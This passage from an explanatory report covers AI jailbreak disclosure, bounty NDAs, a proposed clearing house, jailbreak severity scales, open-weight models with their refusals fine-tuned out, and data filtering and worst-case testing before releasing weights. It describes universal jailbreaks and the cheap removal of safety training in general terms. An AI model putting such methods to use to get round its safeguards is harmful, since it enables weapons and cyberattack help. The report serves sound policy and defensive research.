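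Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that the situation is not much better among the leading developers. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a non-profit that supports AI safety research, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI. Both have found universal jailbreaks and dealt with the companies concerned, so they know the process well, but they are also a party to the dispute over how companies should treat people who find jailbreaks.

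They write that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must be accepted into the programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids them to reveal what they find. The company then grades each report against criteria that the researcher cannot see. Researchers who are turned away, or who refuse to sign, have no safe official route to the developer. Testing a model for harmful answers may also break the company's terms of use, and the legal protection that companies promise to security researchers may not clearly cover jailbreaks.

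Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. SpaceXAI directs such reports to an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. The only response was an automatic reply. That is a poor response to such a serious report, though one case does not show how the company treats every report.

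Google defends its policy by saying that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines, so a disclosure programme is the wrong tool. It relies instead on the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these and found that they could complain about a particular answer but could not describe a method or learn whether anyone had acted. They also dispute that repairs must be slow, because developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic had its new classifier for Fable 5 in service less than three weeks after the shutdown, which supports their point. Google's view is more persuasive about the problem as a whole, because experts keep finding new jailbreaks after each repair.

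### Secrecy for now and secrecy for ever

Developers have a strong reason to want secrecy at first. If a researcher posts a jailbreak before the provider has blocked it, anyone can use it to collect dangerous information, which the provider cannot take back. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking so that they can use AI models to plan attacks and design explosives.

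It may also be worth keeping some details secret after the fix, because a jailbreak that no longer works on one model may still work on another or show an attacker how to devise a variation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, says in its *AI-Cyber Workstream* that experts review all of its material on AI and cyber threats before publication, because such material can itself create risks.

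The current agreements go much further than an embargo. Anthropic's programme for weapons-related jailbreaks forbids participants to disclose any jailbreak, "even resolved ones", without Anthropic's express consent. OpenAI's agreement likewise restricts disclosure of all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Neither agreement sets a date after which researchers may disclose their findings.

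Permanent silence causes the most trouble when several companies' models share a flaw. Suppose a researcher in OpenAI's programme finds a jailbreak that also works on Claude and Gemini. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is legally unclear whether the researcher may tell Anthropic or Google. OpenAI can fix its own model while Claude and Gemini remain exposed to any attacker who discovers the same technique. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, similarly calls universal jailbreaks coordination problems rather than bugs belonging to a single company.

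Governments and the public also don't know how often safeguards fail or how long repairs take. Companies like to advertise that their models have survived outside testing, so they have a motive to keep failures quiet and to grade them as minor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits adds to this motive, because a written record that a company knew of a risk could help someone prove negligence. They offer this as a possible explanation for unanswered reports, but have no direct evidence that any company ignored one for that reason.

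Critics also claim that strict nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) drive people to post jailbreaks publicly. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign away the right to speak just to tell a company about its flaws, perhaps without pay. Users of the technology forum Hacker News made similar complaints about OpenAI's bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, and one who was interested in this kind of work thought an NDA was a lot to ask.

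This evidence is fairly thin. Complaints on a forum show that some people dislike the terms, but they don't show how many would report privately under better ones. Some jailbreakers want attention and would presumably post anyway. But the change that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want would put little burden on the companies. Companies would let a researcher describe a finding in general terms once the company has repaired the flaw or a reasonable period has passed, while the full prompts and harmful answers stay secret. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected developers about the finding.

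This is a sensible compromise for hosted models. People who use ordinary software sometimes need the details of a flaw to decide how urgently to install an update, but users of a hosted model have nothing to install, so they lose little if the exact prompt stays secret. Other developers do need the details, and they can get them privately.

Anthropic already runs something close to this for cyberattacks. After the suspension of Fable 5, it opened a programme that accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks from anyone, without an NDA. Researchers are not paid, but they may tell other affected companies and may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference from its weapons programme to outside pressure, since the government had just forced Anthropic to show that it could handle cyber jailbreaks. The subject matter may also be a reason, because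 defenders can repair software once a flaw is public but have no comparable fix for a published method of making a biological weapon.

### The proposed clearing house

Even with better agreements, a researcher would still have to contact each company separately. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore propose an independent clearing house, modelled on the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Since 1988 CERT/CC has taken reports of software flaws, worked with the affected companies on repairs and published advisories afterwards, and no company can suppress a finding indefinitely by failing to act on it.

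A researcher would report a jailbreak once, to the clearing house. Its staff would check who the researcher was and grade the jailbreak's severity by a common standard, asking outside specialists to judge whether the model's answers were dangerous. The staff would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for repairs. Developers could share examples through the clearing house to train their safety classifiers. When the embargo ended, the researcher would receive public credit and a bounty funded by the developers. The clearing house would also publish how many jailbreaks it had received, how serious they were and how long each company took to fix them.

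Some channels for reporting jailbreaks privately already exist. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process. The Frontier Model Forum also has an arrangement for its members to share information about jailbreaks. Neither can make a company act on what it receives. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use its arrangement.

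The clearing house would create risks of its own. Its collection of working jailbreaks, many of them not yet fixed, would be an obvious target for thieves. Notifying six companies instead of one also means that many more people know about a jailbreak during the embargo, and the slowest company may still be vulnerable when the embargo ends. CERT/CC has operated with similar problems for decades, so they are not decisive objections, but the clearing house would need very good security and would have to decide when to stop waiting for a slow developer.

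It would also need to sort urgent reports from trivial ones, which developers currently do by different and often secret standards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that one company may give its highest grade to a jailbreak that another would consider trivial.

### Grading how serious a jailbreak is

In July 2026, after the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) described it as a way for companies and governments to discuss the risk when somebody gets past a model's restrictions. The scale applies only to cyberattacks. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each step is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

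An assessor scores the jailbreak on four points and adds up the scores. Capability gain is how much more an attacker can do with the jailbreak than with the tools they already have, and breadth is how many different attacks it helps with. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. The assessor may raise the resulting grade, for example because the developer has no fix in sight, but may not lower it. The draft therefore takes some account of whether anyone can neutralise the jailbreak.

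Capability gain matters most, because a jailbreak that scores zero on it gets CJS-0 whatever its other qualities. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner can detect the flaw.

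This rule happens to favour Anthropic's side of the Fable 5 dispute. If other available models could do everything that Amazon's technique unlocked, as Anthropic maintains, Anthropic's own scale would place the technique at CJS-0. The rule is still sound, because it judges a jailbreak by its marginal risk. But a common scale would not have settled the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about whether other available models could do the same things, which is what the first score measures.

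In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a similar framework, also limited to cyber jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* had already compared the idea with CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws, and argued that people need a shared measure for any security problem that nobody will ever fully solve. Kumari (2026), in *Explained*, reports that the Forum's framework grades jailbreaks by what new capability they unlock, how broad that capability is, how easily someone can use them and how easily others can find them. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, advises against relying on the framework until then.

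Assessors score each factor from 0 to 3. Two invented jailbreaks illustrate the scoring. The narrow one helps an expert attack a single kind of target in a way that existing tools do not, and finding it took weeks of work and a lot of computing. The broad one removes nearly all of a model's restrictions on cyberattacks and is simple enough for a beginner to use, but so far only its finder and the developer know about it.

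| Factor | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing tools and models | Close to the model with no safeguards | 2 | 3 |
| Capability scope | One action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of attack | 0 | 3 |
| Ease of deployment | An expert must steer it | A beginner can automate an attack | 0 | 3 |
| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense or special access | Anyone can look it up | 0 | 1 |
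| Sum | | | 2 | 10 |

The scores of 1 and 2 are judgements, and their sum is only a guide to the final rating, which runs from low to critical. Tom's Hardware explains that capability gain also limits how far the other factors can move the rating. The developer should deal with the broad jailbreak first.

If somebody posts both techniques in full, ease of discovery rises to 3 for each, which raises the narrow jailbreak's score from 2 to 5 and the broad one's from 10 to 12. Publication matters more for the narrow jailbreak because hardly anyone would have found it independently. But using it would still require an expert, so the broad jailbreak remains more urgent.

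Suppose instead that a new open-weight model, without any jailbreak, will do everything the broad jailbreak unlocks. The jailbreak's capability gain falls to zero, and its other scores hardly matter. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak with zero gain is not necessarily harmless, and that companies should still deal with it through their ordinary policies. But the example shows a weakness in grading jailbreaks one at a time. Each new jailbreak may add nothing to what attackers can already do, while the total available to them keeps growing.

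### What a private report can protect

A private report lets the developer start work before attackers do. If a repair takes fourteen days and the finder posts the jailbreak on the first day, anyone can use it for all fourteen. If the finder instead reports it privately and nobody else discovers it, the public never gets a working version. Even if someone else discovers it and posts it after five days, people can use it for only nine days.

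The benefit of secrecy therefore depends on how soon somebody else is likely to find the same jailbreak. When a universal jailbreak costs $58 to find, as on Grok 4.5, keeping it secret doesn't delay others for long, and the developer would do better to block the whole family of public techniques. Secrecy is worth more for a jailbreak that took an expert seven hours and a new idea, and most for one that needed months of specialist work.

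Reporting also makes a jailbreak easier to trace. A developer or clearing house that receives a report knows at least one person who has the technique, and can keep a list of everyone it tells. But it cannot know who else has found the technique and kept it secret.

Once someone has posted a jailbreak publicly, reporting it cannot undo the disclosure. A report can still alert a provider that missed the post, so that the provider can block the technique on its hosted model. It does not protect copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded. The AI Security Institute notes that people who run such copies can also switch off any separate monitoring and cheaply remove the model's trained refusals, after which they do not need a jailbreak.

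## Copies of open-weight models with the safeguards removed

Someone who runs a downloaded model can usually train the refusals out of it, and many people have done so and posted the results. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the AI security company 10a Labs counted 3,471 such altered models on Hugging Face, along with 8,164 repackaged copies of them, published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Kembery's claim that sharing cannot be undone is much closer to the truth for these models than for jailbreaks of hosted models.

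### What the developer can no longer do

Anthropic repaired Fable 5 by putting a new safety classifier in front of it, but people who run downloaded weights on their own machines can leave out any classifier. Nobody else sees their requests, so nobody can notice misuse and close an account. They can also ignore any safer version the developer publishes later.

The remaining safeguards are the refusals that training has built into the weights, and fine-tuning can remove most of these cheaply. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites a team that in 2024 removed most of the safety training from a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) for under $200. Seger and colleagues estimate that training Meta's largest Llama 2 model, which is about that size, cost at least $1.7 million, more than 8,000 times as much.

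The same independence protects honest users. When Fable 5 went offline in June 2026, anyone running a downloaded model could keep working. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists among the benefits of open weights that a developer cannot change or retire a model once people have built something on it.

### LLaMA, Alpaca and GPT-4chan

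In February 2023, Meta tried to limit access to the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, but this failed within a week. According to *AI governance challenges part 3*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, several users broke Meta's terms and posted the weights on a number of websites. After that, people could get the weights without applying to Meta.

In March, researchers at Stanford fine-tuned LLaMA into a model called Alpaca for less than $600. They then took Alpaca offline because of safety concerns, but the instructions for making it stayed on GitHub. Since LLaMA's weights were already circulating, anyone willing to spend a few hundred dollars could still recreate it.

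Hugging Face removed GPT-4chan, the hate-speech model that Kembery mentions, after nearly 1,500 downloads. Any one of the people who downloaded it could make it available again by reposting it elsewhere. If 1,500 different people downloaded it, and one person in 500 was willing to repost it, the chance that at least one of them would do so was about 95%. The real number of people was probably lower, because someone who moves to a new machine may download the model again.

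The removal stopped people browsing Hugging Face from coming across the model by accident, but it recalled none of the copies.

### Counting the altered models

There is no register of altered models, so researchers have to search for them. Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for names, tags and descriptions that contained words such as "uncensored". By 9 September 2025 the search had found 8,608 repositories, pages that usually hold one model each, under 1,303 accounts. It would have missed altered models that weren't labelled with any of the search words. It may also have included some unaltered models, because "roleplay" was one of those words.

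10a Labs searched for 55 terms and reviewed everything 15 known producers had published, then used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 results. GPT-5 rejected about 30%. The remaining 12,360 repositories were the altered models and repackaged copies, 547 blends of several models, and 178 harmful datasets. No human checked a sample of the sorting, so the error rate is unknown.

In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) started from a small set of models with their safeguards removed and used machine learning to find more, for a total of about 11,000. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the American public radio station Michigan Public, covers only models altered by one method. Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 of those in May 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024.

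These totals count different things and can't be compared directly, but the growth is clear. Sokhansanj found that new altered models appeared faster and faster through late 2024, but that the increase slowed by the summer of 2025, probably because companies were releasing fewer notable models to alter. Growth soon picked up again after a programmer released a free tool late in 2025 that automated the removal of refusals, which had previously required a good understanding of how a model works inside. 10a Labs counted about 89 new altered models a month in the 22 months before the tool and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. More than two fifths of all the altered models in its survey date from those last few months.

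The number of altered models is a poor guide to how much people use them, though. 10a Labs also found 1,643 programs on GitHub that ran on an altered model or recommended one. About 30 new programs appeared each month in mid-2024, and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. That rise began months before the automated tool came out and coincided with the growth of an online library from which anyone can install a model with a single command. Once a few good altered models are that easy to install, several hundred more make little difference to how much people use them.

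Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads in total. By comparison, a single ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. Hugging Face publishes download counts only for all time and for the last month, so they do not show how demand changed over the years.

The most common size was about eight billion parameters. A model that size takes up about 16 gigabytes and fits on a good home graphics card. Half a year later, 10a Labs found that 41% of the models and copies in its survey had between three and eight billion parameters. The two surveys grouped sizes differently, so comparing them can't establish a trend, but both suggest that people mostly want altered models they can run at home. These models are far weaker than the best open-weight models.

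### What takedowns achieved

The people who alter models and the people who spread them are mostly different. In 10a Labs' survey, only 24% of the people who altered models also repackaged any, which usually means compressing them to run on ordinary computers. Each altered model had an average of 2.4 repackaged copies. Other people's accounts held about 1,800 copies of one person's 192 altered models, and deleting that person's account would not remove any of those copies.

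One large account has already disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its models. It had published 936 repackaged copies, 11% of all those in the survey, but was gone by the time 10a Labs finished its report. 10a Labs does not say whether the site or the owner removed the account and models. It reports that the models remain available in downstream copies but does not say how many, so the evidence is weaker than if someone had searched for all 936 again.

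A platform that wanted to slow the spread would do better to focus on the people who repackage models. Three accounts made 52% of the repackaged copies. Sokhansanj found that downloads were even more concentrated, with 60.6% coming from five accounts. If Hugging Face closed the largest accounts, many users would lose their usual source, at least until somebody else took over the work. Closing them would also remove a lot of legitimate material. One of the three accounts had converted more than 26,000 models, only a small share of which were altered.

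Takedowns do not help trace copies that are already in circulation. CFG thinks tracing them may be practically impossible, because people can store a model offline on any number of devices. Sokhansanj writes that some developers require users to log in before downloading a model, but third parties who repost it often do not. A developer may therefore know who downloaded the original but not who downloaded an altered version.

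### The evil twin

*Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the non-profit FAR.AI, argues that whoever releases a model that others can fine-tune also releases its "evil twin", which is just as capable and will help with any harmful task it can do. The researchers reached this view after fine-tuning models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which then fully complied with requests about weapons and cyberattacks. Newer models seemed more vulnerable than older ones.

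Their warning also covers hosted models that customers can fine-tune. The provider of a hosted model can still delete the twin or close the fine-tuning service, but it has no such control once the weights have been downloaded.

Sokhansanj put 50 harmful requests to 20 altered models and five unaltered ones. On average, the altered models complied with 80.0% of the requests and the unaltered models with 19.2%. Size made no consistent difference. The altered models returned nonsense or an error about 3% of the time, and the unaltered ones never did. A typical altered model is therefore slightly damaged and still refuses about one request in five, although the most compliant one complied with nearly everything. FAR.AI's term "twin" fits what a competent person can make more closely than it fits the average altered model on Hugging Face.

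A more important limit is that the test measured only whether a model answered. A full answer to a question about hacking into a database may be wrong, or may contain only what a search engine would find. FAR.AI allows for this by saying that the twin can do harm only within its capabilities, which are weak if the original model is weak.

In a 2024 paper on the societal impact of open foundation models, Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues made the best-known case for judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond that of closed models and older tools such as web search. By that standard, most of the altered models on Hugging Face probably add very little risk, because they are small and thousands of others will answer the same questions.

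The available evidence on their use gives some support to this view. 10a Labs classed 411 of the 1,643 GitHub programs, a quarter, as plainly malicious, meaning that they were built to do harm or to exploit the missing safeguards. These included tools for fraud and for writing malware. But all 1,643 programs together had only about 11,600 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like, or an average of about seven each. Most of the projects were obscure, though a little-known tool can still do damage if someone misuses it.

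The argument is weaker for the strongest open models, and weakens further as they improve. In July 2026 AISI published a test of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on a simulated attack against a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted model released four months earlier, as far as step 11 and then stalled. The simulation had no active defenders, but GLM-5.2's performance was still well beyond what a person could get from a web search, and reassurance based on 2024 models does not apply to it.

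Judging open models one at a time also has the same weakness as grading jailbreaks one at a time, because the second model with a dangerous ability passes the test by adding nothing to the baseline of what is already available. A hosted model with that ability might be patched next month, which would lower the baseline again, but an open model keeps it from falling permanently. The first release with a new dangerous ability therefore deserves much more scrutiny than later ones, and certainly more than the altered copies.

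Open-weight models also have real benefits. AISI points out that people can run them without sending any data to the developer and can adapt them to special tasks. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, is possible only with the weights.

Open models also put pressure on prices. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* summarises a September 2026 report by Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox. The report found that the best open model scored three points below the leading closed model on a broad index of ability, at 60% of the price. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models, eight of the ten most used in August had open weights. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has described the report as partly advocacy, but the prices are easy to check.

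Nearly all of these benefits depend on the user having a copy that nobody else controls, and so does the danger. A developer that publishes weights for researchers cannot take them back from criminals. It can withhold a particular model, or try to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data so that a copy with the safeguards removed is less useful to them.

### How long a restriction on hosted models lasts

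Suppose a company builds a hosted model with a dangerous new ability and lets only trusted partners use it. If its security holds, outsiders can't get the ability until someone publishes an open-weight model that has it. After that, anyone with enough hardware can run the open model, and removing its refusals costs little. How long the restriction lasts therefore depends on how far open models trail closed ones.

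Several groups have tried to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single index and estimates how long ago closed models reached the score that open models have now. AISI compared the success of open and closed models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and on longer simulated attacks. Mozilla used the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a human. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, published late in 2026, reports a later Epoch comparison of two models.

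| Measurement | Date | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| General index (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | about 4 months |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| Long simulated attacks, best open model (AISI) | July 2026 | just under 7 months |
| Length of task (Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware) | September 2026 | about 4.4 months |
| GLM 5.3 against Claude Opus 5.5 (Epoch AI, in Tom's Hardware) | late 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

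It is unclear whether the gap is narrowing or widening. On cybersecurity, it had narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI's internal tests found for open models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap on Epoch's general index had widened slightly since October 2025.

Tom's Hardware wrote that the lag of open models might grow to nine months. Most of the leading open models are Chinese, and their makers were finding it harder to rent advanced chips abroad and to train on the answers of American models. But in December the researcher Sebastian Raschka found that open models were mostly two to six months behind when they were released, according to a Japanese summary of his figures on HeadTopics (2026).

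Raschka's method partly explains the difference. The lag is always smallest on the day an open model is released. If an open model matches a four-month-old closed model when it is released, and no better open model appears for two months, the lag grows to six months.

All these figures may also be too low. *how far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones that developers cannot prepare for, and concluded that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch's four months would then be closer to eight. The newsletter Interconnects also objects that such tests give every model the same simple tools, while in practice people use each model with the more elaborate software it was trained to work with.

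Many people also cannot run the best open models. The weights of Kimi K3, one of the strongest, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla suggests using at least 64 specialised chips to serve it. The best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the top of the index. A hobbyist with a home computer is therefore much more than four months behind, but a government or a well-funded criminal group could rent the hardware. Running the models can also be cheap. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a less capable open model.

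This limits how long any safeguard on a hosted model can keep an ability from the public. Blocking a jailbreak may do so for some months, after which an open model is likely to offer the same ability. By then the provider's newest model will usually be ahead again, so safeguards will still be useful, but the abilities worth protecting will change over time.

Lags measured in the past may not hold for a sudden jump. In April 2026 AISI saw two of the largest increases in cyber ability since it began testing, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If the past lag of four to seven months held, open models would catch up between August and November 2026. AISI warned that its results did not show whether they would, and late in the year Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese models were falling short on cybersecurity. The cyber abilities of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 may therefore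 have stayed restricted for longer than the average lag suggests. Publishing a method that strengthens existing models could shorten the lag.

AISI calls the lag "preparation time", because defenders with access to the strongest hosted models can use it to find and repair weaknesses before everybody else has similar tools. The altered model will still exist afterwards and nobody will be able to patch it, but it can't exploit weaknesses that have been fixed. This is the only way to neutralise a downloaded model, and it suits cyberattacks much better than biological weapons. Repairs are also slow. A four-month lag is about as long as the embargo on one ordinary software flaw, and many organisations take longer to install the update.

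## Making a model safer before its weights are released

A developer controls every copy of a model until it publishes the weights. Before then, it can keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that the model has little harmful information to give if someone later removes its refusals. It can also attack its own model to learn how much harm an altered copy could do, and then decide whether to publish the weights. Two papers from August 2025 tried these ideas, one on small research models and the other on gpt-oss, an open-weight model that OpenAI released that month.

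### Leaving dangerous text out of the training data

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, and so do most methods that try to make a finished model forget. A few hundred steps of fine-tuning, each a small adjustment of the weights, usually bring the knowledge back. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model would stay ignorant longer of biology that could help someone make a weapon if it had never read about it. The team came from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

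The researchers built a blocklist, the first stage of the filter, by having a language model pick out characteristic terms from about 24,000 documents on dangerous biology. About 92% of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight through. The rest went to a classifier, a small language model trained on some 198,000 labelled examples to tell dangerous biology from other text. The filter discarded any document that the classifier scored above a set threshold. The classifier could still let through an article on food hygiene that mentioned several pathogens.

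The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (pieces of words). They trained one on the unfiltered data. The strongest filter removed every document the blocklist flagged, about one in twelve, without using the classifier. A milder filter used the classifier in the last phase of training, which restored nearly half of the flagged documents. For comparison, the team applied circuit breaking, one of the best existing methods, which disrupts a finished model's internal processing of an unwanted subject.

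Running the classifier took about 0.83% as much computation as training a model. The share should be smaller for bigger models, because the amount of text to classify doesn't depend on the model's size.

The team measured dangerous knowledge safely with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote about fairly harmless facts related to dangerous ones. The original test was easy to game, since always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side.

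The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. They scored lower than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice questions, though circuit breaking lowered the scores further. The team found no loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

Filtering had a much clearer advantage when the researchers tried to put the knowledge back. They fine-tuned the models on papers about the missing subjects for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance, more than ten times as much as the best earlier methods provided. Circuit breaking failed even when the team fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia text, so an honest user who adapts such a model could remove its safeguard by accident. The same fine-tuning did not change what the filtered models knew about biological threats.

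The team also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology papers with false information and added the results to the training data, hoping that teaching a model falsehoods would protect it better than leaving gaps in its knowledge. This gave no convincing benefit and often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions.

### Dangerous information in the prompt

Filtering the training data limits what a model learns, but a user can still paste a document into the prompt or let the model search the web. O'Brien and colleagues prepared 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. A non-expert would find the questions hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models answered well when the abstract was in the prompt.

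Circuit breaking made the models much worse at using such a passage, so the two methods work better together. But no combination protected against someone who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

The researchers point out that a person who can find the right passage could simply read it. That is a fair point about this test, because the passage contained the answer. But the test did not measure whether a model can combine information from many papers or work out why an experiment failed. If it can, the researchers' point is less reassuring, because a beginner could not get that help just by reading.

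### How long the ignorance lasts

O'Brien and colleagues concede that ten thousand steps is not a lot. The 305 million tokens are about one part in 1,800 of the text the models had trained on. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such fine-tuning run would cost about $50, and that someone with suitable data could reverse the filter for less than $100. They assume that the 17 hours on two chips reported in the original paper covered all four of its runs. If each run took that long, one would cost about $170, which is still far less than filtering the data cost. The filtering took a day and a half on 80 chips, or about $11,500 at $4 an hour for each chip.

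Computing power is therefore not much of an obstacle, but getting the data may be. The WMDP documents and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues expect assembling truly dangerous material to require rarer expertise. They do not know how much of that material an attacker would need.

Filtering is much less durable when the missing data is easy to get. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the AI Security Institute, trained some protein language models without viral proteins. These models learn patterns in the building blocks of proteins and help scientists predict the effects of mutations. Filtering made the largest model clearly worse at predicting these effects in viruses, mostly in the family that includes HIV, and no worse for other proteins. But public databases hold the missing sequences, and fine-tuning on them restored even the largest model's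 performance for about $80 or less.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared removing individual words and phrases from training data with removing whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. When they removed words and phrases, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, learned so little medicine that a model trained on unfiltered data could have reached the same level with one seven-thousandth of the compute. For whole-document removal, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both methods became more effective as the models grew, but Rathi and Radford warn that much larger models might learn a dangerous subject from the few passages the filter misses.

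In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also used medicine as the test topic, and combined filtering with active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They measured how much fine-tuning the model needed to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. At about a billion parameters, the model needed 2.09 million tokens with filtering and suppression, and 0.10 million with filtering alone.

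Suppression therefore made the attacker's job about 20 times longer. But the model with filtering alone recovered after about one three-thousandth of the fine-tuning used in *Deep Ignorance*. The subjects, model sizes and measures of recovery differed. A model can probably pick up the vocabulary and style of medical papers, which improves its predictions, long before it can answer an expert's questions. The public therefore learns very little from a developer's token count unless the developer also says what counted as recovery.

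*TamperBench* (2026), which tried nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, reports the same problem. It describes "a crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation" in research on tamper resistance, meaning how well a safeguard survives changes to the weights.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Filtering reduces the risk by an uncertain amount, so a developer still has to find out how much risk remains. Developers of open models had usually reported how often a model refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected that refusal rates describe only the released version, which attackers can alter. They made altered copies of the larger of the two gpt-oss models and tested them before OpenAI released gpt-oss.

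OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with good technical knowledge and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They removed the model's refusals and tried to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because gpt-oss was not close to a worrying level in that area.

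For comparison, the researchers used OpenAI's hosted model o3 and three open models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it could meaningfully help a beginner create a known biological threat.

On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on practical know-how that is hard to find in papers, and did worse on the other three. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The non-profit SecureBio helped run four more tests, on which the altered model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access. On most of OpenAI's biology tests, at least one existing open model matched or nearly matched the version of gpt-oss from before the harmful training.

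In cybersecurity, the extra training hardly helped. The altered model scored below o3 on the hacking puzzles that OpenAI held back for the final test. In simulated attacks on whole networks, every model scored zero without hints.

OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little biological risk but would not significantly advance what the best models could do. The results contributed to its decision to publish the weights. It did not release the altered copies and only outlined its methods, because publishing the copies or the full methods could have helped attackers.

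OpenAI did not give the rival open models the same harmful training. They would probably have scored higher with it, so the comparison more likely overstates than understates what gpt-oss added. However, OpenAI ran most of the tests itself and had an interest in the results because it had a product to release.

OpenAI had also filtered hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. The cut seems to have had little effect. With refusals removed from both models, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose data had no such cut. This result is compatible with *Deep Ignorance*, where the strong filter removed everything the blocklist caught, because a model trained on half as many biology papers may still learn most of the biology.

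### Why the estimate has a date

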